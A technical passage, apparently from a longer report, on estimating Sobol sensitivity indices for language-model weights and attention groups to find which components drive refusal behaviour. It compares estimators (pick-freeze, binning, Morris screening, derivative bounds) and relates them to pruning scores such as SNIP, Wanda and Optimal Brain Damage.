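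$$Y = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t - \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $R$ is a set of tokens that typically open a refusal. This is cheap, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. The weak point is the choice of tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) contrasts a refusal list that includes "Sorry", "cannot" and "I" with a compliance list that includes "Sure" and "Here", but "I" can also open a helpful answer. The paper has a useful check: it repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of control lists of the same size, made up of other tokens. If a component pushes no harder towards refusal than towards a typical control list, its effect is not specific to refusal. The same check would work for Sobol indices.

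A score can also be too narrow. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of the phrase "I can't" as their score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This was very low even for prompts that the model refused. In one experiment, their cut-off for predicting a refusal was about −28, which is a probability of less than one in a trillion. Variation at that level may have little to do with what the model writes. They had another language model judge the full answers to establish whether the model had refused.

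The refusal rate, the share of prompts refused, is closer to what users experience, but it saturates. If a score never changes, its variance is zero and the Sobol indices are undefined. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that moderate noise in over 90% of random directions would leave the score on a set of harmful requests unchanged. Scores based on likelihoods varied smoothly.

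Saturation can also create interactions, so that two weights look like backups for each other mainly because the score has a ceiling. Suppose that each weight is on half the time, that the intact model has refusal log-odds of 6, and that removing either weight lowers them by 4. The log-odds are then 6 with both weights on, 2 with one on and −2 with neither. The effects add up, so each weight has an index of 0.5 and the pair index is 0. The corresponding refusal probabilities are 0.998, 0.88 and 0.12, which give a pair index of 0.21. An analyst who records only whether refusal is the likelier outcome gets the OR rule, with a pair index of 0.33.

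Graded answers contain the most information. A person or another model reads each answer and classes it as, say, a refusal, a safe reply, nonsense or compliance. Zong and colleagues inspected every answer by hand and counted safe replies separately from refusals. Peng and colleagues searched for refusal keywords instead, which is faster, but the search counted a pretrained model as refusing when it only repeated its system prompt. Grading is slow because answers must be generated and read in every run, and the grades must then be turned into numbers. Scoring partial compliance as 0.5 rather than 0.9 changes the variance and may change the ranking. The best compromise is probably to use log-odds for most runs and grade a sample of answers as a check.

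### Which prompts to include

Averaging the score over all prompts gives one index per weight, but opposite effects on different prompts cancel. If a weight raises the log-odds by 2 on half the prompts and lowers them by 2 on the other half, the average doesn't change and the weight's index is zero. Analysing each prompt separately reveals the effect and can reuse the same perturbed networks. Indices can differ greatly between prompts. For one component of GPT-2 small, Guo and colleagues report a sensitivity index of 0.18 over all their factual prompts but 0.93 for prompts about one type of relation.

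The behaviour score should also include benign prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones. In one of Zong and colleagues' transplants, the hybrid that received the safety-trained MLP weights refused 19 of 30 harmful prompts in a paired test set, which would look like a clear success on its own, but it also refused 11 of 30 benign ones. The hybrid that received the attention weights refused 5 harmful prompts and no benign ones. In a second pair of models, the MLP hybrid refused 21 of 30 harmful prompts and no benign ones, but the test included only five benign prompts.

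Subtracting the log-odds of refusal on benign prompts from those on harmful prompts gives a single score for how well the model distinguishes the two. However, a weight that raises both log-odds equally does not change this score, even though it controls the overall tendency to refuse. Computing separate indices for harmful and benign prompts avoids this problem.

The analysis should also include ordinary tasks, because some weights matter to everything the model does. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes models, such as OLMo, in which a few individual weights are critical to performance. Zeroing the largest weights of Gemma-2-9B-it, by contrast, did no harm. In a model like OLMo, one of these critical weights could have a high index for refusal without being specifically connected to safety.

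### A Sobol-style method for language models

Guo and colleagues have come closest to applying these ideas to a language model, with a method they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. The method perturbs activations, not weights, and they tested it on factual recall and two similar tasks, not on safety. They divide the model into one attention group and one MLP group per layer, which makes 24 groups in GPT-2 small and 56 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The score $Y$ is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a wrong alternative.

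The method changes the vector that one group adds to the residual stream at the position where the model gives its answer. A "swap" replaces this vector with the one that the same group produces on another prompt, the donor, and a "zero" intervention replaces it with zeros. The rest of the network then runs as usual and gives a new score $Y'$. Each intervention has its own index,

$$ST = \frac{E[(Y - Y')^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

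where the mean and variance are taken over prompts. To see where the 2 comes from, fix everything outside a group and draw the group's values twice, independently. The squared difference between the two scores is on average twice their variance, so the formula gives the total index. A swap approximates such a second draw. Zeroing always inserts the same value, so its index uses the same scale without being a true Sobol index.

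Each task used 500 matched pairs of prompts. To keep the replacements plausible, Guo and colleagues chose each donor prompt from the ten most similar to the original in score and in the size of each layer's contribution. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moves "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the possible next tokens.

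On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the swap index ranks the first MLP 1st of the 24 groups. Standard scores rank it 9th by zero ablation, 11th by direct contribution to the output and 13th by a gradient-based estimate. Swapping alone doesn't explain the difference, because squared indices for zeroing and for replacement with an average activation, reported in an appendix, also rank the first MLP 1st. The ordinary zero-ablation score seems to average the drop in $Y$, so increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. Squaring prevents this.

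The size of the index depends on the replacement. For the first MLP, it is 0.18 with matched donors, 0.20 with random donors, 0.10 with Gaussian noise and about 0.08 with zeros. The index also depends on what the donor shares with the original prompt. In a separate set of prompts, donors with a different subject and a different relation (such as "is a citizen of") gave an index of 0.21. The index fell to 0.08 when the donor had the same relation, but only to 0.17 when it had the same subject. The first MLP therefore seems to pass on information mainly about the relation.

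Subtracting the zero index from the swap index shows whether wrong information does more damage than no information. For the first MLP, the difference is +0.10 on factual recall and −0.12 on a task where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The sign therefore describes a component's role in a particular task rather than a fixed property of the component. On the recipient task, the tenth attention layer has the largest positive difference, +0.45. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer has the largest swap index of any group on factual recall, and its difference is strongly negative.

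Guo and colleagues tested the rankings by keeping only the two highest-ranked groups and zeroing the other 22 at the answer position. GPT-2 small's accuracy on factual recall was 70.0% with the top two groups by the swap index and 57.4% with the top two by zero ablation. The intact model reached 91.2%, and random pairs of groups averaged 59.5%. With four groups, the swap index lost its advantage, at 75.4% against 78.0% for zero ablation, and with eight the two were almost equal. These results support the swap index's choice of the top two groups, but not its ranking as a whole.

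The method also perturbs only one group at a time, so, like single ablations, it can miss a group that has an intact backup.

### Networks that training would not produce

A true total index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the intervention may have pushed the network outside its normal range of activations. Too few samples or an unstable variance could also produce such an estimate. In GPT-2 small, estimates exceeded 1 for 3 of the 72 combinations of group and task, all in the first layer. In one of these cases, where the task was to continue a repeated pattern, swapping the first MLP's output moved the correct token from 1st to 3,408th place. An index below 1 does not guarantee that the intervention was realistic. On factual recall, no estimate exceeded 1 in the two groups tested, even with randomly chosen donors.

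Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the swap index can be from an ideal Sobol index:

$$|ST - ST^*| \le \frac{16B\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}} + 3\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}}{v_0}.$$

Here $B$ is the score's largest possible magnitude, and $v_0$ is a lower bound on its variance in the ideal case. The error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{int}}$ measures how much a swap differs from a genuine second draw, and careful matching reduces it. Matching doesn't remove the other error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$, which arises because the activations of different groups depend on each other, whereas the ideal index assumes they are independent.

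Perturbing the weights independently avoids this second error. But training adjusted the weights to work together, and changing them independently produces networks that no training run would. Corrupting a model's activations with Gaussian noise can cause a similar problem. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), this produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English in 6 of 10 test cases. The paper notes that such breakdowns inflate the gap between the normal and corrupted models, which its results are divided by. Its main findings still held under a gentler corruption that used neutral words.

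Breakdowns would also distort Sobol indices by inflating their denominator, the total variance. Suppose 1% of perturbed networks break down and their refusal log-odds fall by 10, while ordinary effects on refusal have a variance of 0.25. The breakdowns add about 1 to the variance and make up four fifths of the total. The highest-ranked weights would then mostly be those the model needs to work at all.

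Each remedy has a drawback. Smaller perturbations cause fewer breakdowns, but they rarely disable a component together with its backup. Values from a related model are realistic individually, but most combinations of them are still new. Coordinated perturbations that imitate real training updates would be more realistic, but the variance would no longer divide cleanly among the weights. Discarding the broken networks causes the same problem, because if certain combinations of changes tend to break the model, the changes in the remaining networks are no longer independent.

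## Estimating the indices when there are very many weights

Sobol indices are averages over all the ways the weights could change, so an analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. In each run, the analyst perturbs the network, tests it on all the prompts and records one behaviour score. The standard design estimates the first-order and total index of every weight, but the number of runs it needs grows with the number of weights. Methods that need fewer runs either leave out the total index or only bound it.

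### The pick-freeze design

The standard design, called pick-freeze, starts with two tables of random perturbations, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows (one per run) and $d$ columns (one per weight). For each weight $i$, the analyst then makes another table, $A_B^{(i)}$, by copying $A$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. Each row of $A_B^{(i)}$ therefore describes a network that differs only in weight $i$ from the network described by the same row of $A$.

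Several formulas turn the scores of these networks into total indices. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight of them on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. They also varied the number of runs, the input distributions and the amount of interaction. A formula by Jansen was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating the size of each index:

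$$\hat T_i = \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $f(A)_v$ is the score of the network in row $v$ of $A$. The swap index of Guo and colleagues has the same form.

In the earlier AND example, the model refuses only when both weights are on, and each is on half the time. Exchanging $w_1$ changes the score only if $w_2$ is on and the two tables have different values for $w_1$, which happens in a quarter of the rows. The formula's numerator is therefore 1/8, and dividing by the variance of 3/16 gives $T_1 = 2/3$, as before.

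The same runs also give the first-order index. The networks in $B$ and $A_B^{(i)}$ share only weight $i$, so the covariance of their scores is $V_i$, the variance that the weight explains on its own. In the AND example, both networks refuse in 1/8 of the rows. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/16, leaves $V_1 = 1/16$, and dividing by the total variance, 3/16, gives $S_1 = 1/3$.

Jansen's formula is useful when most weights are irrelevant. If a weight has no effect, the two networks in each pair get the same score and the estimate is exactly zero. However, the method requires $N(d+2)$ runs. For a model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, analysing every weight with $N = 1{,}000$ takes about 8 trillion runs. Analysing the 1,024 heads takes 1,026,000, and analysing 64 layer groups (the attention and MLP parts of each layer) takes 66,000.

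At one second per run, the analysis would take about 250,000 years for the weights, 12 days for the heads and 18 hours for the layer groups. Each one-second run has to cover every prompt, so with 100 prompts, even the analysis of layer groups requires 6.6 million passes through the model. It requires far more computation if the model must write out its answers.

A thousand rows may also be too few. In the earlier example, where any one of ten weights is enough for a refusal, the model complies in only one of 1,024 settings. A table of 1,000 random settings has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no compliance, in which case the estimated variance is zero and the indices are undefined.

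Analysts often reduce the number of model runs they need by fitting an emulator, a fast-running statistical approximation of the model, and computing the indices from it. For their ten-parameter model of material strength, Francom and Nachtsheim got much the same indices from an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs as from two million runs of FAST, a method that varies each input periodically. Pick-freeze estimates from nearly 1,000 runs were very uncertain. The emulator was the most accurate method until tens of thousands of runs were available.

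Francom and Nachtsheim suggest one type of emulator, the Gaussian process, for data sets with 10 to 100 runs per input. For the 64 layer groups, that would be 640 to 6,400 runs, far fewer than 66,000. But for 8 billion weights, even ten runs per weight would be 80 billion runs. Emulators might also struggle with refusals that hold steady under weak noise and then drop abruptly, because they have to estimate where the drop occurs from a few runs.

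### Sorting existing runs into bins

Given-data estimation avoids the exchanged columns. The analyst perturbs all the weights at once in every run and uses the same runs to calculate every index. For weight $i$, the analyst sorts the runs into bins by the value of that weight and compares the variance of the scores within the bins with the total variance:

$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{M} P_k\, s_k^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

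where $M$ is the number of bins, $P_k$ is the share of runs in bin $k$, and $s_k^2$ is the variance of their scores. If the weight matters on its own, runs with similar values of it have similar scores, so the variance within bins is smaller than the total. For a weight that is simply on or off there are only two bins, and the method amounts to comparing the average scores of the two sets of runs.

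In *A Model-Free, Partition-Based Approach to Estimating Sobol' Indices from Existing Datasets*, Zhang and Chen (2025) point out that the number of runs needed for first-order indices no longer depends on the number of inputs. They also analyse how the number of bins affects the error. Wide bins make the index too low because they group together runs in which the weight has quite different values, while narrow bins make it too high because they contain few runs, so their averages differ by chance. Zhang and Chen recommend increasing the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the number of runs, and using fewer bins for inputs with small indices.

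In their tests, each with 500 runs and three inputs, binning was more accurate than two rival methods that also use existing data. But with thousands of inputs, chance differences between bins become a serious problem. In the simplest version of the estimator, they add about $(M-1)/N$ to the index of a weight that has no effect. With 50 bins and 10,000 runs, this is only 0.005 per weight, but over 1,000 such weights it adds up to 4.9, although true first-order indices cannot sum to more than one.

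Portone and colleagues, the Sandia National Laboratories team that analysed two image networks, found an error of this size in a test function with 1,000 inputs. The true indices summed to 0.35, but the unfiltered estimates summed to 4.37. Anyone using the method on a large network therefore has to separate real indices from noise.

### The Sandia analysis of individual weights

Portone and colleagues would have needed about 174 million runs to use pick-freeze with $N = 1{,}000$ on their larger network. Given-data estimation took 750,000 runs, but the table of perturbed weights would have filled about a terabyte of memory.

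They solved this with a streaming algorithm. It uses the first runs to fix the edges of the bins. For each bin of each weight, it stores only the number of runs and the mean and variance of their scores. After each batch of runs, it updates these three numbers and discards the batch. The results were about as accurate as those from processing all the runs together, even when the algorithm set the bin edges from only two runs per bin.

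The type of bin mattered more. Each bin usually holds an equal number of runs. When the inputs had a normal distribution, this made the estimate of one index in a simple test function clearly too low, even with 100,000 runs, because the outermost bins were wide and the average output changed fastest there. Bins of equal width reduced the error, so Portone and colleagues used those for the networks.

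They set a noise threshold using the negative estimates, which must come from sampling error because a true index is never negative. They added a mirror image of these estimates on the positive side and calculated the standard deviation of the combined set. They treated any index below four standard deviations as indistinguishable from zero.

This threshold assumes that the noise is roughly symmetric, which depends on the distribution of the scores. In tests where the scores had a skewness of 6.3 (anything above 1 is high), the noise was only mildly lopsided after 1,000 runs. With a skewness of 63, it took about 100,000 runs to reach the same point. In the earlier example, where 1% of perturbed networks break down, the scores have a skewness of about −7, so occasional breakdowns need not rule out the approach.

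The smaller network detects bright points in synthetic satellite images of 10 by 10 pixels. The team simulated 50,000 random versions of the network's 10,696 weights and scored each version by its average estimate of peak brightness over 5,000 images. The 209 first-order indices above the threshold of 0.00065 summed to 0.97. The ten largest summed to 0.52, and eight of them belonged to the first layer, which has only 72 weights.

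The larger network sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes, such as cats and ships. The score was its accuracy on 1,000 test images. Fewer than 1% of its weights, 1,205 in all, passed the threshold of 0.0000484, and their combined index was the 0.28 mentioned earlier.

Portone and colleagues think the smaller network's sum of 0.97 is probably too high, because it would leave almost no room for interactions, but they did not measure interactions in either network. In the larger network, the 172,923 weights below the threshold could account for all the missing variance if their true indices averaged 0.000004, about a twelfth of the threshold. For refusal, it would matter whether the missing variance came from interactions or from many small separate effects, because weights with separate effects would not act as backups for one another.

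Some of the 1,205 weights are probably false positives. If the noise had a normal distribution, only five or six useless weights would pass a threshold of four standard deviations. But noise in binned estimates is skewed towards positive values, and a rough calculation that allows for this gives about a hundred false positives. Weights also pass the threshold more easily when the error raises their estimate, which inflates the sum of the selected indices.

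The team expects that storing the 209 selected weights more precisely would make the smaller network's output much steadier. They left verifying how much of the variance these weights explain to future work. Pick-freeze could measure this by treating the selected weights as one group. With $N = 1{,}000$, the analyst needs only the tables $A$, $B$ and a copy of $A$ with the selected columns taken from $B$. These 3,000 runs give both the first-order and the total index of the group. The same test would work for any set of weights proposed as the source of a model's refusals.

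### What more runs could and could not find

For a weight with no effect, the standard deviation of the estimated index is about $\sqrt{2(M-1)}/N$. With $M = 50$ bins and $N = 750{,}000$ runs, four standard deviations come to 0.000053, close to the threshold in the Sandia study. In a revised version of their paper, Portone and colleagues prove this $1/N$ rate and show that errors for weights with a real effect shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

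If a few of a model's 8 billion weights each had a first-order index of 0.01, the method could find them with a modest number of runs. A threshold of four standard deviations would let through at least 250,000 useless weights, but a threshold of ten would exclude practically all of them. With 20,000 runs and 50 bins, ten standard deviations would be about 0.005, so an index of 0.01 would exceed the threshold. Storing the running statistics would take about 10 terabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible.

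If the variance is spread evenly over the weights, detecting the index of any single weight is infeasible. First-order indices sum to at most one, so their average over 8 billion weights is at most 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering a detection threshold of even four standard deviations to that level would take about 320 billion runs. The number of runs does not formally depend on the number of weights, but it grows as the indices get smaller, which happens when the behaviour is spread over more weights.

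Given-data estimation also does not give usable total indices at this scale. Estimating $T_i$ directly requires runs that agree on every weight except $i$. Random sampling practically never produces such runs, so pick-freeze constructs them. The Python package pyfirst includes a nearest-neighbour method for total indices, which searches for runs that almost agree. This can work with few inputs, but if each of 10,696 weights is on half the time, two random runs differ in about 5,300 weights, and even the nearest neighbour is hardly any closer.

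Pairs of weights are more manageable because the analyst can sort runs by two values at once. With 50 bins per weight, though, each pair needs 2,500 bins, and the larger Sandia network has about 15 billion pairs. Portone and colleagues note that indices for interactions need many more samples, and they leave those indices to future work. A later section covers methods for finding a small number of strong interactions among attention heads.

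### Cheaper screening

Screening methods try to identify unimportant inputs without estimating the indices. The Morris method, the classic example, starts from a random setting of the weights, changes one weight by a fixed step $\Delta$ and records the elementary effect:

$$EE_i = \frac{f(w_1, \dots, w_i + \Delta, \dots, w_d) - f(w)}{\Delta}.$$

The analyst repeats this from $R$ different starting points, which takes $R(d+1)$ runs for all the weights. The average size of a weight's effect, ignoring sign, shows how much the weight matters. The standard deviation shows whether the effect depends on the starting point. In the two-weight OR example, switching one weight on raises the score by 1 if the other is off and leaves it unchanged if the other is on, so the effects have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. A weight that always added 0.5 would have the same mean but a standard deviation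 of zero.

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, describe two weaknesses of the Morris method. It can miss effects over distances much smaller than the step, and a large standard deviation could come from either an interaction or a curved response to one weight. Small samples are also a problem when there are many backups. In the example with ten redundant weights, switching one on matters only if the other nine are off, which happens at one starting point in 512. With ten starting points, the method would give the weight a score of zero about 98% of the time, although its total index is about 0.5. A low Morris score therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a weight is unimportant.

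Derivative-based measures come with such a proof. They use the slope of the score with respect to each weight, squared and averaged over the perturbed networks:

$$\nu_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right].$$

If the analyst adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_i^2$ to each weight, the total index satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 \left(E\left[\partial f/\partial w_i\right]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \;\le\; T_i \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_i^2\, \nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

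Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, derive the upper bound from a Poincaré inequality, which states that a function's variance is at most a constant times its average squared slope. The inequality holds because a function with gentle slopes everywhere cannot vary much. With all the other weights fixed, the score is a function of $w_i$ alone, so the inequality limits its variance. Averaging this limit over the other weights gives the upper bound on the total index. For Gaussian noise the constant is $\sigma_i^2$, and if the score changes linearly with the weight, both bounds equal the true index.

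The great advantage of these bounds for neural networks is that they need little computation. Reverse-mode differentiation, which training software uses to compute gradients, gives the slopes for all the weights at once. According to Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, this takes no more computation than six ordinary runs, however many inputs there are, so upper bounds for every weight take the equivalent of at most $6N$ runs. With Gaussian noise, the same slopes also give the lower bounds.

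| Units | Number of units | Pick-freeze ($N = 1{,}000$) | Morris ($R = 10$) | Derivative-based bounds ($N = 1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer groups | 64 | 66,000 runs | 650 runs | equivalent of 6,000 runs |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 1,026,000 runs | 10,250 runs | equivalent of 6,000 runs |
| Weights | 8 billion | 8 trillion runs | 80 billion runs | equivalent of 6,000 runs |

A low upper bound on a weight's total index shows that the weight has little effect on the score under the chosen noise, even through interactions. Roustant and colleagues suggest treating an input as unimportant if its bound is below about 5%. That threshold is far too lenient for billions of weights, but the bounds can be added because a group's total index never exceeds the sum of its members' total indices. So if the bounds for 7 billion weights sum to 0.01, those weights together are involved in at most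 1% of the variance.

A weight can have a high upper bound and still have a small total index. Suppose that the score is $w_1 + 0.1\sin(100w_2)$ and that both weights have Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The second weight makes the score oscillate rapidly but only slightly, so its total index is only about 0.005. Its average squared slope is 50, compared with 1 for the first weight, so a ranking by slopes would put the weights in the wrong order. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings can differ greatly for strongly nonlinear models.

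Refusal may be one of these cases. If it collapses abruptly as noise increases, the slopes are very steep around the drop, and the upper bounds could be too high to rule out many weights. The estimated bounds could also be too low, because the true average includes the steep region but a limited sample of perturbed networks may miss it. Gradient scores used for pruning are more likely to miss it, since they usually measure slopes only at the trained weights.

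The method also needs a score with informative slopes, so log-odds are suitable but a count of refusals is not. The upper bound also does not apply when weights are either on or off. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A function could equal 0 in the first range and 1 in the second, and rise only in the gap. Its slope would be zero wherever the input can fall, although its value varies. Similarly, the slopes of a network's score with a weight on and with it off do not limit how much the score changes between the two settings.

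An analyst interested in removing weights could instead multiply each weight by a random factor between 0 and 1. If each factor is uniformly distributed, the upper bound is $\nu_i/(\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y))$, with slopes taken with respect to the factor. For a score that changes linearly with the factor, this bound is about 22% too high. Kucherenko and Song give another bound that is exact in the linear case because it counts slopes near the middle of the range more heavily. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends such weighted bounds to other distributions.

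An analyst could use these bounds to filter the weights before a pick-freeze test. The analyst would set aside the weights with the lowest bounds, treat the rest as one group and estimate that group's indices with 3,000 runs. Because the pick-freeze test uses whole changes in the score instead of slopes, it could reveal whether any of the weights set aside matter.

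## How the indices relate to the scores used for pruning

Most pruning methods rank weights by local scores, which can be computed without running the model with perturbed weights. When the noise is weak, several of these scores give the same ranking as Sobol indices. The rankings diverge when the noise is stronger or when weights can compensate for each other.

### The main local scores

The simplest score is magnitude, the size of the weight. It ignores what the weight does, so a small weight that multiplies a large activation can get a low score even if the network depends on it.

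SNIP, a method for pruning a network in one step before training, scores each weight by estimating how much the loss $L$ (the error that training minimises) would change if that weight were set to zero. The change is roughly $-w_i g_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and the score is the absolute value, $|w_i g_i|$. *Robust Pruning at Initialization* (2020) analyses the same score under the name "sensitivity-based pruning".

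Wanda, a pruning method for large language models, needs no gradients. It scores each weight $W_{ij}$ by multiplying the weight's size by the norm of its input $x_j$ over a sample of text. Removing the weight changes output $i$ of its layer by $W_{ij}x_j$ at every token, and the Wanda score is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes over the sample.

Diagonal Fisher information measures how strongly a weight affects the model's output probabilities. It is the average, over examples, of the squared gradient of the log-probability. Pruning methods multiply it by half the squared weight to estimate the effect of removing that weight.

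Scores based on curvature are older. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed in *Optimal Brain Damage* using the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to estimate the damage from deleting a weight. They assumed that training had converged, so that all slopes were zero, and that the loss was nearly quadratic. They also assumed that the effects of separate deletions add up, which let them ignore every off-diagonal entry. The full matrix had 6.5 million entries for their network of about 2,600 weights, and would have 64 billion billion for a model with 8 billion weights.

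Their network classified handwritten digits. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the total. After that, the prediction was too low, partly because the neglected off-diagonal entries had become more important.

Three years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the off-diagonal entries. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes a weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. It scores each weight by the increase in error that remains after this adjustment. They compared it with magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage on a nine-weight network trained on XOR, and each method chose a different weight to delete. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the problem, but the other two could not, even after retraining.

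| Score | Formula | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert w_i \rvert$ | the weight |
| SNIP | $\lvert w_i g_i \rvert$ | one average gradient |
| Wanda | $\lvert W_{ij} \rvert \, \lVert X_j \rVert_2$ | inputs to the layer |
| Diagonal Fisher | $F_i = E\left[(\partial \log p(y \mid x)/\partial w_i)^2\right]$ | a gradient for each example |
| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac12 H_{ii} w_i^2$ | diagonal of the Hessian |
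| Optimal Brain Surgeon | $w_i^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$ | inverse of the whole Hessian |

### From output variance to gradients and curvature

A short calculation connects these scores to Sobol indices. The derivation is original, not taken from a published paper. Suppose that the analyst adds independent Gaussian noise $\delta_i$ with variance $s^2$ to every weight. From here on, let $g_i$ and $H_{ij}$ be the first and second derivatives of the behaviour score, instead of the loss. Near the trained weights, the score is approximately

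$$Y \approx f(w) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

To get the ANOVA terms, subtract the average of $\delta_i^2$, which is $s^2$, and add it to the constant:

$$f_i = g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}(\delta_i^2 - s^2), \qquad f_{ij} = H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

Each term now averages to zero over any one of its weights, as the decomposition requires. For Gaussian noise, $\delta_i^2$ has a variance of $2s^4$ and is uncorrelated with $\delta_i$, so the variances are

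$$V_i = s^2 g_i^2 + \tfrac12 s^4 H_{ii}^2, \qquad V_{ij} = s^4 H_{ij}^2.$$

The numerator of the total index also includes all of the weight's pair terms:

$$T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) = s^2 g_i^2 + \tfrac12 s^4 H_{ii}^2 + s^4\sum_{j\neq i} H_{ij}^2.$$

As the noise gets weaker, the terms in $s^4$ shrink faster than the term in $s^2$. Unless all the slopes are zero, both indices approach $g_i^2/\sum_j g_j^2$, so ranking weights by Sobol index becomes the same as ranking them by squared gradient.

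If the noise is proportional to each weight's size, $s^2$ becomes $s^2w_i^2$. The first part of $V_i$ is then $s^2(w_i g_i)^2$, the square of the SNIP score times a constant. The second part is $2s^4(\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2)^2$, the square of the Optimal Brain Damage score times another constant. At a minimum, all slopes are zero and only the second part remains, so first-order indices rank the weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage does.

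Training does not minimise a model's refusal log-odds, so the slopes of the log-odds are usually not zero at the trained weights. For such a score, SNIP matches the sensitivity indices more closely when the noise is weak.

Weight $i$ contributes a variance of about $s^2 g_i(x)^2$ on prompt $x$, which averages to $s^2E[g_i(x)^2]$ over prompts. If the score is the log-probability of an output sampled from the model, this average is $s^2F_i$, where $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information. Averaging the score over all prompts before computing the variance gives $s^2(E[g_i(x)])^2$ instead, so slopes of opposite sign cancel.

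Fisher information also discounts prompts on which the model is confident. If the only outcomes are refusal, with probability $p$, and compliance, the Fisher information on one prompt is $p(1-p)$ times the squared slope of the log-odds. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, but about 0.0025 when the log-odds are 6. So a weight that influences only clear-cut refusals can have a low Fisher score even if it strongly affects the log-odds.

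Wanda fits the pattern too, but for the output of a weight's own layer. Before any nonlinear step, that output is linear in the layer's weights, so the weights don't interact in producing it. Under proportional noise, the squared Wanda score is therefore exactly proportional to the variance that a weight contributes to the output it feeds, summed over tokens. The score doesn't measure what later layers do with that output.

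### When the rankings differ

Take two weights with slopes $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 0.5$ and second derivatives $H_{11} = 0$, $H_{22} = 4$ and $H_{12} = 2$. The squared gradients are 1 and 0.25, which makes the first weight look four times as important as the second. The formulas above give these indices for weak and strong noise:

| Noise $s$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Pair index | $T_1$ | $T_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
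| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

With weak noise, the indices rank the first weight higher, as the gradients do. Above a noise level of about 0.31, they rank the second higher, because its curvature contributes more than the first weight's slope. If both weights equal 1, SNIP ranks the first higher, Optimal Brain Damage ranks the second higher, and magnitude ranks them equally.

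With only two weights, the interaction adds the same amount to both total indices and can't change their order. It can with a third weight. Suppose that either of two weights is enough for a refusal, as in the earlier OR example, and let the score vary smoothly between on and off:

$$f = 1 - (1-w_1)(1-w_2) + 0.4\,w_3,$$

with all three weights trained to 1. At that point the slopes and the diagonal curvatures of the first two weights are zero, and only $H_{12} = -1$ shows that they matter. SNIP, Fisher information and Optimal Brain Damage would all give both weights a score of zero if they used this $f$. The total indices are 0.06 for each of the pair and 0.94 for the third weight when $s = 0.1$, but 0.61 and 0.39 when $s = 0.5$.

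Optimal Brain Surgeon also fails to detect the pair, even though it uses the off-diagonal entries. Hassibi and Stork approximate second derivatives by averaging products of first derivatives over the training examples, and these products are zero when the first derivatives are zero. This approximation is closely related to Fisher information.

Pruning in stages can partly avoid this problem. Once the first OR weight is deleted, $f$ depends directly on the second, whose slope rises from 0 to 1. Le Cun and colleagues recalculated the scores after each round of deletion and retraining, which would protect the second weight unless both were deleted in the same round.

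In a large network, gradients may be a poor guide to the indices even when the noise is weak. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s$, a typical slope is $g$, and a typical off-diagonal second derivative is $h$. A weight's interactions with $d$ others contribute $s^4dh^2$ to the variance, compared with $s^2g^2$ from its own slope, so the interactions dominate once $s$ exceeds $g/(h\sqrt d)$. For 8 billion weights, this threshold is about 89,000 times smaller than $g/h$. This estimate may overstate the problem if most pairs of weights hardly interact. It could also understate it, since the quadratic approximation leaves out all interactions among three or more weights and would fail badly near an abrupt loss of refusals.

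### Pruning with variance-based indices

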